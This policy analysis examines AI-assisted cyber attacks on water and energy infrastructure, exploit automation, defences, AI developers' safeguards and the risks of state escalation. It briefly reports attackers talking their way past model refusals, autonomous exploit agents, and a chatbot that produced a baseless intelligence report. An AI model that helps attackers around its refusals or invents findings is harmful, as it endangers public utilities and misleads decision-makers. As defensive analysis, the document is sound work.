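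In February 2026, the United Arab Emirates said that terrorists had used AI in cyber attacks against it. Good evidence that terrorists had begun to use AI against infrastructure would be important, but a government's statement about its own attackers is not enough to establish this. Investigators would need the attackers' files or the model developer's records to show what the AI did and whether the attackers were terrorists.

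### Where there was AI, and where there was damage

The best evidence of AI use comes from cases with no physical effects, and nobody has shown that the attackers used AI in the two cases that had them.

| Case | What AI did | Evidence for AI's role | What the attackers reached | Physical effect | Suspects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Carried out much of the hacking | Strong: the developer's own records | Some of about 30 targets, none known to be a utility | None reported | Chinese state-sponsored group |
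| Monterrey, January 2026 | Wrote tools, recognised the gateway, tried passwords | Strong: files from the attack | Office network and the gateway's login page | None known | Unknown |
| Taiwan, July 2026 | Mapped systems, guessed passwords, stole records | Strong, but from one company | Government systems; energy companies only scanned | None reported | Chinese-speaking operator, perhaps close to the state |
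| US waterworks, July 2026 | Nothing known | None public | PLCs and operator screens | Lost pressure, flooding, boil-water notices | Iran-linked groups |
| British power plant, summer 2026 | Nothing known | None public | Unknown | Four-day shutdown | Iran-backed hackers |
| Siemens controllers, August 2026 | Wrote scripts | Moderate: five agencies' word, no files | Data in some exposed PLCs | None reported | Not named |

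This pattern exists partly because the attackers wanted different things. The agents in Taiwan were stealing records, which involves the kind of office work that models do well. The waterworks attackers wanted disruption, which they could easily cause without AI because the PLCs were exposed and had weak passwords. The Siemens campaign is the only one in the table where attackers reportedly combined AI with access to industrial controllers. That makes it the most worrying of the six, even though it has not damaged anything.

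The pattern may also reflect what investigators can find. They learned how the Taiwanese operation worked because they found its archive online, and a more careful attacker would not leave one there. Operators who simply reset a waterworks' PLC and resume service don't learn how the intruder wrote the script. The public record probably understates how often attackers use AI, though there is no good way to estimate by how much.

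### A forecast for 2028

In a speech accompanying the annual review of Britain's NCSC on 3 November 2026, the agency's head, Richard Horne, said the country would probably face AI cyber attacks on its critical infrastructure by 2028. He expected AI to let attackers find and exploit "vulnerabilities that have been tolerated for far too long" on an unprecedented scale, perhaps with AI-powered ransomware (ABC News, *UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure by 2028, official says*, 2026).

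Horne's main example was an attack in October, when hackers turned up the temperature in the refrigeration units of French supermarkets and the food thawed. The units were obsolete and connected directly to the internet with default passwords. Similar equipment elsewhere in Europe was affected, including in Britain, where NCSC staff worked through the night to contact its owners. Horne said this was not an AI attack, but he used it to show how much neglected equipment an attacker with AI could exploit.

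The forecast is hard to assess because Horne did not specify, at least in the reported remarks, how much of an attack AI would have to carry out. If a few AI-written scripts are enough, the forecast is safe, because the attacker in Monterrey had already used AI against a water utility ten months before the speech, and Britain is unlikely to go another two years without a similar case. There is no public example of AI running an attack from start to finish and cutting off people's power or water. Cyber range tests suggest that the best models could now handle the office network stage of such an attack if nobody was watching the network, but not necessarily the stage against industrial systems.

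The NCSC also judged in its review that AI was more likely to improve and scale up existing methods than to find entirely new vulnerabilities. This fits every case in the table, but it may not hold until 2028. The week before Horne spoke, governments and companies were rushing to fix two critical flaws in a programming language used by about 70% of the world's websites. Researchers had found the flaws with AI's help. A month later, AISI reported that OpenAI's Astra models had done original security research while breaking into AISI's hardest cyber range.

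For water and energy operators, old weaknesses are the more immediate danger. The NCSC advised updating devices, restricting administrators' access and keeping backups. Horne has an interest in urging organisations to spend more on security, but even if the forecast is wrong, operators who follow this advice would be better protected against the people who attacked the fridges.

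## Whether defenders can keep pace

The NCSC's advice to update devices works only if operators install a fix before attackers learn to exploit the flaw. Until recently, installing it within a few weeks was often fast enough. AI has cut the time available, and many OT operators can do little to install fixes faster.

### From patch to attack

When someone finds and reports a flaw in a piece of software, its maker publishes a correction, known as a patch. Attackers can then compare the software before and after the patch to find roughly where the flaw was, and write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw. A system is exposed from the day attackers have a working exploit until the day its operator installs the patch.

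Writing an exploit used to take scarce experts a long time. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) notes that the 2017 WannaCry attack came 59 days after the patch that would have stopped it. Of 25 flaws that the security company Mandiant analysed in 2020, 16 took a month or more to exploit.

Xiao and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, tested how well Claude Mythos Preview could turn security patches into working exploits on its own. Given 18 patches for the part of the Firefox browser that runs programs in web pages, it built exploits for eight of the flaws in roughly 12 hours, the first in just under an hour. Mozilla publishes changes to Firefox's code before it releases the finished update, so that first exploit would have been ready 18 days before users could install the fix. The model also built eight exploits from 21 patches for the core of Windows,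 at an average cost of about $2,000 each. Microsoft had rated one of those flaws as unlikely to be exploited.

These exploits were only parts of an attack. The Firefox ones worked against a single component run outside the full browser, and the Windows ones help only an intruder who can already run programs on the machine. An attacker also has to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection, but writing the exploit was the step that most needed rare expertise.

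Attackers have begun to automate the whole sequence, from finding a flaw to exploiting it. In November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that attacks by AI agents had crossed "a significant threshold". Google's analysts had found a system, which they named exploit_agent, on an exposed server. Riley (2026) reports in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* that the system continuously compares popular web software before and after each patch, drafts an exploit when it identifies a likely flaw, and runs it without waiting for a person. Two months earlier, Google had said it had not seen attackers use a fully autonomous system of this kind.

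Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reports that data on the server pointed mainly to French media, entertainment and education websites as victims, and that Google named no group or state, though comments in the code were in Russian. None of the victims were utilities. Web software is a convenient target for such a system because its code is easy to obtain and there are many copies to attack, whereas the firmware of a programmable logic controller (PLC) is harder to get and to test against.

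A flaw in ordinary office software can give attackers a way into a utility. In late August, attackers exploited two flaws in PaperCut, which manages office printers. Once the flaws were public, researchers used language models to write working exploits within a day. Three days later, another campaign was under way, probably also relying on language models. Riley reports that it hit hundreds of organisations and that in one of them the intruders gained administrator rights over the network within minutes. A waterworks with the same printer software and no barrier between its office network and its pump controls would have had less than a week to react.

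Much of the exploit code that AI writes does not work. Within days of the 21 October release of patches for two flaws in the web programming language PHP, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared, and most failed. Google thought AI had probably written them. Defenders still have to sort through such code, because a single working exploit is enough for an attack.

Patching does not protect against a zero-day, a flaw that attackers exploit before the maker knows about it. Otto reports that Google counted 22 zero-days in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. One month is weak evidence of a trend, and people may have found many of these flaws without AI. Google expects attackers to prefer flaws with a published patch to zero-days, because the patch reveals information that helps them exploit the flaw.

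### Why the waterworks cannot simply patch faster

Office computers can often update themselves. Xiao and colleagues cite Microsoft's automatic patching service as a fast process, which typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of an organisation's machines and forces a restart on day 11. At the hypothetical waterworks, the vendor and the operator still have to test the patch and schedule a shutdown. AI might shorten the testing, but the operator would still have to keep the town supplied with water while the server restarts.

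The table compares the two, assuming the waterworks installs a patch after 90 days. That figure is invented but not extreme for equipment that runs continuously.

| | Patch installed after | Days exposed if an exploit takes 30 days | Days exposed if an exploit takes 1 day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office computer | 11 days | 0 | 10 |
| Control server | 90 days | 60 | 89 |

The faster exploit exposes the office, which was previously safe, but the office can respond by patching within a day or two. The control server was already exposed for two months, so the faster exploit adds proportionally less to its exposure. The bigger change for the waterworks is that more people can attack it during those two months, because an attacker no longer needs to be an expert or hire one.

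Many weaknesses in OT have no patch because they are not programming errors. Examples include default passwords and protocols that let anyone on the network send commands to a PLC. Most of the lockouts at American waterworks in July 2026 relied on weaknesses of this kind, so faster patching would not have prevented them.

### Protection that works against any attacker

An exploit, whether written by a person or an AI, is useless against a controller the attacker cannot reach. The usual protective measures work at different stages of an attack, and for a small utility most of them require staff time more than money.

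| Measure | What it interrupts | Main cost to a small waterworks |
|---|---|---|
| Taking controllers off the internet | Finding the target and getting in directly | Driving to the site, or setting up a protected link |
| Separating office and control networks | Moving from an office computer to the pumps | Equipment, a specialist to install it, and upkeep |
| Strong passwords and a second proof of identity | Getting in with a default, guessed or stolen login | Changing every device; some old ones cannot comply |
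| Monitoring | Exploring the network and altering controllers | Software, and someone to answer its alarms |
| Rehearsed manual operation | No step of the break-in, but it limits the harm | Regular practice and enough trained staff |

After the July attacks, federal agencies advised utilities to disconnect OT from the internet "where feasible", according to Kramer, Butler and Teplinsky (2026, *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems*). The qualification matters to a waterworks with two employees, because the remote link lets them both go home at night. If the pumping station is half an hour away, daily visits would take 365 hours of driving a year, perhaps a fifth of a full-time job. A protected remote link takes less work, but a badly configured one can let attackers in, as happened at the smaller Polish heat plant.

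Improving passwords is the cheapest first step for defenders. An unusual password was enough to keep Claude out of the industrial gateway in Monterrey. An old PLC that cannot check a password may have a key switch that prevents reprogramming, like the one at the Saudi plant, and turning the switch costs nothing.

Separating a utility's office network from its control network would limit the damage from something like the PaperCut attacks. It can also help the utility avoid a precautionary shutdown like Colonial's, because a company that is sure the two networks are separate has less reason to stop operations.

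Experts disagree about how well monitoring works against AI. Google found that agents running without restrictions leave a noisy trail, which makes them easier to detect. Paul Shaver of the security company Armadin told Sabin that agents can already explore a network and analyse large amounts of data without necessarily setting off alarms. Both could be right, since an agent that reads files it has permission to open makes far less noise than one that tries thousands of exploits. Either way, an overnight alarm doesn't help a utility that has nobody on duty to see it. For the smallest waterworks, a monitoring service that several utilities share is probably more useful than software of their own.

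Manual operation is the fallback when the other measures fail. It kept the water flowing in New Jersey, but it requires enough staff who have done it recently and know which valves to open.

### What AI companies can do

The companies that build AI models can also try to slow attackers down, for example by withholding a dangerous model from the public, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in free use. None of the 11 launch partners mainly makes industrial controllers.

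The partners found flaws far faster than anyone could fix them. Anthropic said on 22 May that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious ones. Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Outside security firms and Anthropic checked 1,752 of the flaws that the model had rated serious in these projects, and found that 90.6% were real but only 62.4% were serious. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75 of them, or 14%. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down because they could not keep up.

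In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the prominent security expert Bruce Schneier called the project "a fantastic PR move", noted that almost none of the reported flaws had been patched, and complained that Anthropic would not release the details. Timing partly explains the low number of patches, since the industry usually allows 90 days before a flaw becomes public and many of the reports were only weeks old. His complaint about the details is harder to dismiss. Publishing unpatched flaws would help attackers, but until Anthropic releases the details, outsiders have to trust its count.

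Schneier also denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws. Xiao and colleagues' results suggest that Mythos Preview's main advantage was in exploiting them. Claude Opus 4.8 triggered 11 of the 18 Firefox flaws, compared with 14 for Mythos Preview, but it turned only two into working exploits, against eight for Mythos Preview. These tests are also Anthropic's own, and they started from patches, so they don't settle which model is better at finding unknown flaws.

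Restricted release gave defenders a short head start. Within about a month of AISI's first report on Mythos Preview, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed one of the same simulated attacks. In October, Anthropic (2026) conceded that Glasswing had not yet brought "a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

Once a model is public, its developer has to rely on refusals and account monitoring, and there is little evidence of how many attacks these prevent. The attackers in Taiwan talked their way past refusals, and Anthropic banned the Monterrey intruder's accounts only after he had got into the utility's office network. Monitoring did give Anthropic a detailed view of the Chinese espionage campaign, which let it warn others. In May 2026, the company wrote that nobody, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to release a model as capable as Mythos Preview to the public.

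Refusals also hinder defenders, because a utility testing its own network asks a model for much the same help as an intruder does. Trusted access is meant to solve this problem. The developer checks who a customer is, then removes some restrictions. Anthropic expanded its version on 6 October to three levels of access, which include its most capable models. The check should make it harder to pass off an attack as a test, as long as attackers can't steal or borrow a defender's account.

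The best evidence that defenders benefit from strong models comes from software companies. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older model. Business customers using a less powerful Claude model patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly because they were correcting their own code and did not have to wait for volunteers. A waterworks cannot correct the code in its programmable logic controllers, so it benefits only if the manufacturer finds the flaw, issues a patch and supports the particular controller the waterworks owns.

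None of these controls cover open-weight models. Exploit_agent could use several hosted models and others running on the attackers' own machines, so a company that cancelled their account would have removed only part of the system. In the Frenos tests, the best open-weight model was well behind the leading models at planning industrial attacks, which suggests that controls on hosted models still deny attackers some capability. How long that lasts depends on how quickly open-weight models improve, which no single company can control.

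### A withdrawn rule and a season of free help

The delay is useful only if utilities use it to improve their security, and in the United States nobody can make most waterworks do so. In 2023, the EPA issued a memo that interpreted existing regulations as covering the cyber security of water systems. States and industry groups challenged it in court, and the agency withdrew it. Kramer and colleagues write that the EPA can still require risk assessments and emergency plans, and can order a utility to fix a critical flaw in an emergency, but has no clear authority to set broad security standards. Many small systems fall outside even these powers.

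About 45,000 American water systems are small, serving 3,300 people or fewer, while roughly 4,500 are medium-sized and 450 are large. Kramer and colleagues also cite an estimate that about 80% of all systems lack even basic security measures. The main advantage of a rule over advice is that it would have reached utilities that would not act voluntarily. But without funding, it would have required a two-person waterworks to do work it lacks the time and skills for. The opposition came partly from the states.

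Senators Amy Klobuchar and Adam Schiff have since proposed a bill that combines the two. It would set stricter standards for some systems than for others and provide $600 million a year for water security. Divided evenly among about 50,000 systems, that comes to $12,000 each a year, which might pay for a specialist to set up a secure remote link but not for a permanent employee.

Federal support seems to have declined. Mayuresh Dani of the security company Qualys told Sabin that recent cuts to federal cyber security resources, and uncertainty over grants to states and towns, were leaving communities more vulnerable. Qualys sells security products, and his remark included no figures, so it is hard to tell how much help the utilities have lost.

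Several offers of free help followed the July attacks. On 31 August, the White House launched Project Watershed 250, a six-month trial in Texas that it had been preparing for months before the attacks. *Trump administration tests cyber and AI tools to secure Texas water systems* (Sabin, 2026) lists 13 companies, including Microsoft, Google and Dragos, that are providing services to find weaknesses and strengthen defences. Officials want to learn from the trial before they decide on other states.

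Anthropic followed on 8 October with a Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, which provides models, threat research and on-site engineers. The program combines these with security companies' expertise, according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure*. Later that month, Accenture, Dragos and the SANS Institute set up a $10 million foundation for up to 500 water, electricity and gas utilities. Greig (2026), in *Tech trio launches $10 million initiative to help under-resourced utilities bolster cybersecurity*, reports that utilities with less than $100 million in annual revenue can apply, a group that includes 97% of utilities by the founders' count. In November, a new group began helping rural water utilities in 26 states get free support, according to Geller (2026), in *Water utilities in 26 states getting free cybersecurity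 help*.

The foundation's money comes to $20,000 per utility, which is substantial for a small town. But even if all 500 places went to water utilities, they would cover only about 1% of the country's water systems. The utilities that apply are also likely to be those already worried about security. Kramer and colleagues call the Texas trial well intentioned but say it does not address the underlying causes.

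Most of these programmes offer tools that find weaknesses, but a waterworks with exposed controllers and default passwords often needs someone to spend a week fixing them. Glasswing had the same problem on a much larger scale. The foundation's offer to install the tools and train staff, and Anthropic's engineers on site, would therefore probably help a small utility more than another scan.

### Does AI favour the defence in the end?

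The optimistic case rests on software makers seeing their code before attackers do. In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, deSouza (2026) expects companies to build AI into software development, so that it catches flaws before release and leaves code "more difficult to exploit than ever". Anthropic predicts the same. A single patch also protects everyone who installs it, while an attacker has to break into each victim separately, though AI makes that easier too.

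Google and Anthropic both sell AI to defenders, which gives them a reason to be optimistic, but they also warn of a dangerous period first, in which AI finds flaws faster than people fix them. The evidence from 2026 fits that warning well. The Firefox figures also give some support to their optimism. Mozilla controls its code, releases updates about once a week and can deliver them to users automatically. Defenders may well gain the advantage where all three conditions hold.

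Almost none of AI's benefits to defenders extend to a pumping station. *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a description of such infrastructure as "hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix". Better code in new programmable logic controllers does not protect the ones already installed. If every controller sold from 2027 onwards were flawless, and utilities replaced their equipment evenly over 15 years, the upper end of NIST's usual range for equipment lifetimes, two thirds of controllers in service would still be old ones in 2032. Attackers would have had five more years of better AI models to use against them.

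Old infrastructure is therefore an exception to the optimistic forecast, but it can still be protected. An old controller with a dozen known flaws can be reasonably safe if nobody outside the plant can send it a message, and utilities know how to arrange that. AI could help them list their equipment, check firewall rules and find undocumented modems, but staff would still have to visit the sites to disconnect them.

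## How an attack on infrastructure can become a crisis between states

A break-in at a small waterworks can become an international matter before anything stops working. The utility can disconnect an undocumented modem without knowing who was using it, but its government will want to know, especially if it suspects that another state was preparing to cut off the water during a war.

### Volt Typhoon

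The best-known case of suspected pre-positioning involves Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government says works for the Chinese state. According to *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026), the group broke into the networks of organisations on the American mainland and on Guam, a Pacific island with large US military bases, from mid-2021. Microsoft exposed the group in May 2023 and judged, with medium confidence, that it wanted to be able to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis, which analysts usually take to mean a war over Taiwan.

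CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024) concluded with high confidence that Volt Typhoon was preparing to disrupt operational technology, mainly in communications, energy, transport and water. The American agencies relied heavily on the fact that spies who get into an office network usually copy documents, while Volt Typhoon stole passwords, explored the network and then did little except return for the current passwords. At one victim, it probably copied the password database from three servers over four years. It had kept access to some networks for at least five years, and in one confirmed case it had reached a control system and could have moved on to a second.

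That is good evidence of pre-positioning, since a small water company has little information that would justify five years of effort. It doesn't show that China has decided to use the access. In *The Cyber Gap*, Ferren, Segal and Doshi of the Council on Foreign Relations argue that China wants leverage in peacetime as well as the ability to cause havoc in a war. China has called Volt Typhoon an American invention, but the Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials at a private meeting in Geneva had indirectly linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan, and that the Americans present took this as an admission.

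Volt Typhoon has kept operating despite being exposed. In early 2024 the FBI and the Justice Department disrupted a network of hijacked routers that hid the origin of its attacks. *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026) reports that the group came to rely more on a replacement, which researchers at Black Lotus Labs call Silent Train. The hackers link several compromised devices into a chain, use it for about four hours on average and clean up afterwards. They can build a new chain in under two minutes, so the authorities have no fixed network to take down. Black Lotus Labs has notified hundreds of victims, including water and energy organisations. *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cites sources who said that Energy Department facilities were also affected.

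The 2024 advisory describes people typing commands by hand, sometimes adjusting and repeating them. A route into a utility stops working when the utility changes a password or replaces a firewall, so someone has to keep checking each route and finding alternatives. Bahrami and colleagues argue that AI could take over this work. An agent that did it reliably would let a state with far fewer hackers than China keep access to hundreds of sites.

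Pre-positioning is most dangerous during a crisis. Suppose American investigators find intruders in Guam's power company during a standoff over Taiwan. The intruders may have been there for years, but American commanders could reasonably fear losing electricity that night. China would know that the utility was about to change its passwords, which would give it a reason to use its access before losing it. The discovery could therefore push both governments to act quickly, even if neither wanted a war.

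### How more countries get involved

Governments often act through groups they can disown. This protects the sponsor but gives it less control over the attack. A proxy with AI agents might lock staff out of 300 pumping stations when its sponsor wanted only a warning at three, and the victim could easily assume the sponsor had ordered all of it. *Securing Cyberspace for Peace* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), reports that state-affiliated hackers also use criminals' tools and sometimes the criminals themselves. It warns that the resulting ambiguity can delay responses, create mistrust and raise the risk of mistaken retaliation.

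Attacks can also spread through suppliers. In 2017, Russian military hackers hid the destructive malware NotPetya in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. Foreign companies with offices in Ukraine used the program too, and the malware spread through their networks around the world. The White House estimated the damage at about ten billion dollars. In February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, an attack on a satellite internet service used by the Ukrainian military also cut off remote monitoring of some 5,800 wind turbines in Germany. The turbines kept running, but the attack had affected energy companies in a NATO country that was not fighting in the war.

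When countries share a power grid, an attack on one can affect the other. The 2003 blackout, which began with ordinary faults in Ohio, cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. In the Volt Typhoon advisory, Canada's cyber security centre said that the direct Chinese threat to Canadian infrastructure was probably lower than the threat to American infrastructure, but that an attack on American infrastructure would probably affect Canada too. An attacker who wants to punish only one government may therefore have to deal with the other as well.

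A government can also blame the wrong country. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, someone broke into American military computers. Officials suspected Iraq, and the timing made that convincing. Within weeks, investigators found that the intruders were two teenagers in California and a young Israeli who was advising them. Nobody retaliated.

### How investigators attribute an attack

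Investigators usually begin with the victim's computers. They compare the malware with samples from earlier attacks, trace the servers that controlled it, and note when the attackers worked and what they looked for. They may also get records from a company that rented the attackers a server. Intelligence agencies add information from intercepted messages, human sources or the attackers' own computers. De Volkskrant reported in 2018 that Dutch intelligence had hacked a security camera in a Russian group's building and could watch its members come and go. Analysts then weigh this evidence and who stood to gain, and state how confident they are. Accusing anyone in public is a separate, political decision.

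Code is useful evidence of who carried out an attack because programmers have habits and reuse their work, but attackers can forge that evidence. The hackers who disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea planted traces of North Korean malware in their own code, and some analysts initially blamed North Korea. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

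Malware code can strongly affect how confident investigators are about who carried out an attack, as an example with invented numbers shows. Investigators of a blackout consider two suspects, State A and State B, equally likely to be responsible, so the odds are 1 to 1. They then find an unusual feature in the malware that appears in 45% of A's attacks and 5% of B's. The feature is nine times as likely to appear if A carried out the attack, so the odds rise to 9 to 1, or 90% confidence that A was responsible.

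Now suppose both states use AI models to write their tools, and the models write in much the same style. The feature still appears in 45% of A's attacks but now also appears in 30% of B's, so it is only 1.5 times as common in A's. The odds that A is responsible become 1.5 to 1, a probability of 60% (1.5 out of 2.5). At this level of confidence, a government that retaliated against A would hit the wrong country four times in ten, compared with once in ten before.

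| What investigators have | Odds that A did it | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Even suspicion, no evidence | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Even suspicion and distinctive code | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| Even suspicion and AI-written code | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| The same, and a server that A is six times likelier to have used | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| Strong suspicion of A (4 to 1) and AI-written code, but no server | 6 to 1 | 86% |

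The fourth row shows how other evidence can make up for the loss. But multiplying the ratios assumes the clues are independent, and they may not be, because a forger who copied A's code might also rent a server where A usually does.

The last row is more worrying because confidence is almost as high as it was with distinctive code, but most of it comes from what officials believed before the investigation. In a real crisis, officials rarely start at even odds, because the victim usually has an obvious enemy. As technical evidence weakens, that enemy becomes easier to frame. Considering motive does little to prevent this, since anyone who wanted to start a conflict between two states would choose a moment when one of them had a motive.

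The example probably overstates how much investigators depend on code. Volt Typhoon left very little malware to compare, and the agencies still attributed its intrusions to the Chinese state. Attackers who use AI can also leave new evidence, such as a hosted model's records or the archive of working files in the Taiwan case. But Silent Train shows that a careful group can make its servers hard to trace as well, so investigators have to rely more on intelligence.

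AI may make it harder to prove publicly who carried out an attack than for intelligence agencies to find out privately. Security companies can publish code for others to check, but a government can seldom publish an intercept without losing its source. If AI makes the code weaker evidence, other governments would increasingly have to take the accuser's word. Attribution is also slow and open to dispute, as the December attacks in Poland showed.

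### Why AI might make escalation more likely

A government hit by a blackout can restore the power first and retaliate a month later, whereas incoming missiles might force it to respond within minutes. Some worry that AI leaves governments less time to decide, because an agent can take over a test network in less than a day and a campaign could reach many utilities before investigators understand the first break-in. But the pressure to act sooner would come mainly from voters, or from commanders who feared that the blackout was the start of an invasion.

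AI can also lead people to interpret events too hastily. According to a CNN report relayed by the Chinese technology site Huxiu, an American intelligence analyst used a chatbot in the spring of 2026 to examine a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces were preparing to board when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. CNN had four sources, but the Pentagon would not comment. The incident involved no hacking, but a false report about who had attacked a power grid could set off a military response in the same way.

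Another worry is that a victim mistakes reconnaissance for an attack, which could happen more often now that agents make scanning easy. A government that saw someone probing 200 utilities in one night might think a war was starting, though a single criminal with a few agents could be responsible. The third worry is that more groups will be able to provoke a crisis. Intelligence services have generally had reasons to avoid a war with their targets' governments, but a terrorist group may want such a war.

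### Why cyber operations have rarely escalated

These fears are older than AI agents, and researchers have found little support for them in past cyber operations. In *Cyber Strategy* (2018), the political scientists Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Ryan Maness studied 192 cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2014. Only about 6% won a concession from the target. Victims usually responded with an action of similar or lower severity, if they responded at all. For example, Iran's best-known response to Stuxnet was probably a series of attacks that slowed American banks' websites.

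In *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019), Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider gave Americans scenarios in which an enemy used different means to cause comparable harm. Respondents were less willing to retaliate with force after a cyber attack than after a conventional or nuclear one, which suggests that they treat cyber attacks as a separate category whatever the damage.

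In *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace* (2023), Erica Lonergan and Shawn Lonergan attribute this restraint largely to how cyber operations work. States need secret access that takes time to get, so they can't always retaliate when they want to. The effects are usually limited and uncertain, and secrecy lets both governments avoid a public confrontation. A cyber attack can also replace a more violent response. After Iran shot down an American drone in June 2019, President Trump called off an air strike, and the United States reportedly attacked Iranian computer systems instead.

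One exception came in May 2019, when Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said housed Hamas hackers. But the two sides were already exchanging rockets and air strikes that weekend, so the hacking did not start the fighting.

However, the record covers mostly mild attacks, and the absence of escalation in a small sample is only moderately reassuring. Even if none of the 192 operations had started a war, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.6%, by the usual statistical rule for events that have not yet happened. At a hypothetical rate of 0.5%, 13 operations a year, roughly the average in the study, would produce one war about every 15 years, while 130 a year would produce one about every year and a half. This assumes the additional operations would be as provocative as the old ones, which is doubtful if most involve activists switching off pumps.

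### Would cheaper physical damage change this?

In *The End of the Gray Zone?* (March 2026), Bahrami and colleagues discuss "gray zone" operations, which cause trouble for another state without amounting to armed conflict. They think the old limits on these operations are disappearing. They accept that no cyber weapon has yet been powerful and reliable enough to force a state to change course by itself, but they expect AI to make this possible.

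Victims have usually recovered from cyber attacks quickly, as Ukraine did in 2015. In their most original argument, Bahrami and colleagues claim that the damage becomes effectively permanent when attackers cause it faster than victims can repair it. As a hypothetical example, if a grid's engineers can fix eight faults a day and attackers cause six, most of the power stays on. If AI agents cause twelve, the backlog grows by four a day and reaches 28 after a week. Some damage would also take far longer to repair. In a 2007 American test, engineers wrecked a 27-ton generator by sending it harmful commands. According to the paper, replacements for the largest transformers take 18 months to three years to arrive.

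The calculation assumes that the attackers can keep causing faults. Engineers can prevent the agent from causing new faults by that route if they switch to manual operation, as Ukraine's did, and disconnect remote control, though they may have to run the grid less efficiently for months. The paper proposes AI benchmarks as a measure of attack speed, but those tests have mostly measured hacking on networks without defenders. Bahrami and colleagues call their grid scenario theoretical and acknowledge that no complete AI-enabled campaign of this kind is publicly known. Several of them work for companies that sell AI security products.

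The paper's best real examples are attacks on Iran that it attributes to Israel. One disabled payment systems at about 80% of Iranian petrol stations in 2021, and another hit about 70% of them in 2023. An attack on a steel mill in 2022 spilled molten metal and started a fire. There is little evidence that AI helped with these attacks, and the paper found no confirmed change in Iran's behaviour. The attacks also give some support to the Lonergans' argument, because Iran suffered physical damage and national disruption from a hated rival and did not respond with open war.

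The findings on restraint therefore probably apply to brief outages and broken equipment, even if AI makes them common, because most governments will still not want a war over such limited damage. Kreps and Schneider's result is particularly relevant because they held the harm constant, although their survey respondents had not suffered that harm themselves. The Lonergans' explanation rests partly on the effects of cyber attacks being limited and unreliable, so it would be weaker if AI made them severe and dependable. None of the three studies covers an outage that lasted weeks and killed many people, because no cyber attack has caused one. Restraint after much smaller attacks is not a good reason to expect it after one that severe.

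### Deterrence when the culprit is uncertain

A state can try to deter an attack by threatening to retaliate. Cyber weapons are poor threats, because an enemy who is shown one learns what to fix. Bahrami and colleagues argue that AI could solve this problem for attackers. A state that can keep finding new ways in loses little by revealing one, so its threats become more believable. That might discourage attacks, but it would also make bullying a weaker neighbour more tempting.

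Threats of punishment also depend on attribution. A victim that is only 60% confident of who attacked it may hesitate to retaliate, and an attacker who expects this has less to fear. Ferren and colleagues conclude that American attempts at deterrence have not changed China's behaviour, even though attribution was not the obstacle. They recommend attacking Chinese hacking operations directly, preparing sanctions, and setting mandatory security standards at home. Security standards help even when attribution is doubtful, because a separated control network keeps attackers out whoever they are. China could, however, mistake attacks on its hackers' systems for preparations for something larger.

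### Hotlines and the US-China incident channel

Governments have long kept lines of communication open for use in a crisis. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use a similar link between their nuclear risk centres for cyber incidents, and the Obama administration used it in October 2016 to warn Russia about interference in the American election. Since 2024, a UN directory has listed officials whom other states can contact about a cyber incident. A government can use these links to ask another whether it was responsible before acting, but the other government doesn't have to answer truthfully, or at all. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

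The newest channel is specifically for AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September 2026, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Both governments announced it within a week, after Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington. Their statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are short and nearly identical. They establish a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI (which the White House calls "super intelligence") and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. China's foreign ministry added that the two militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

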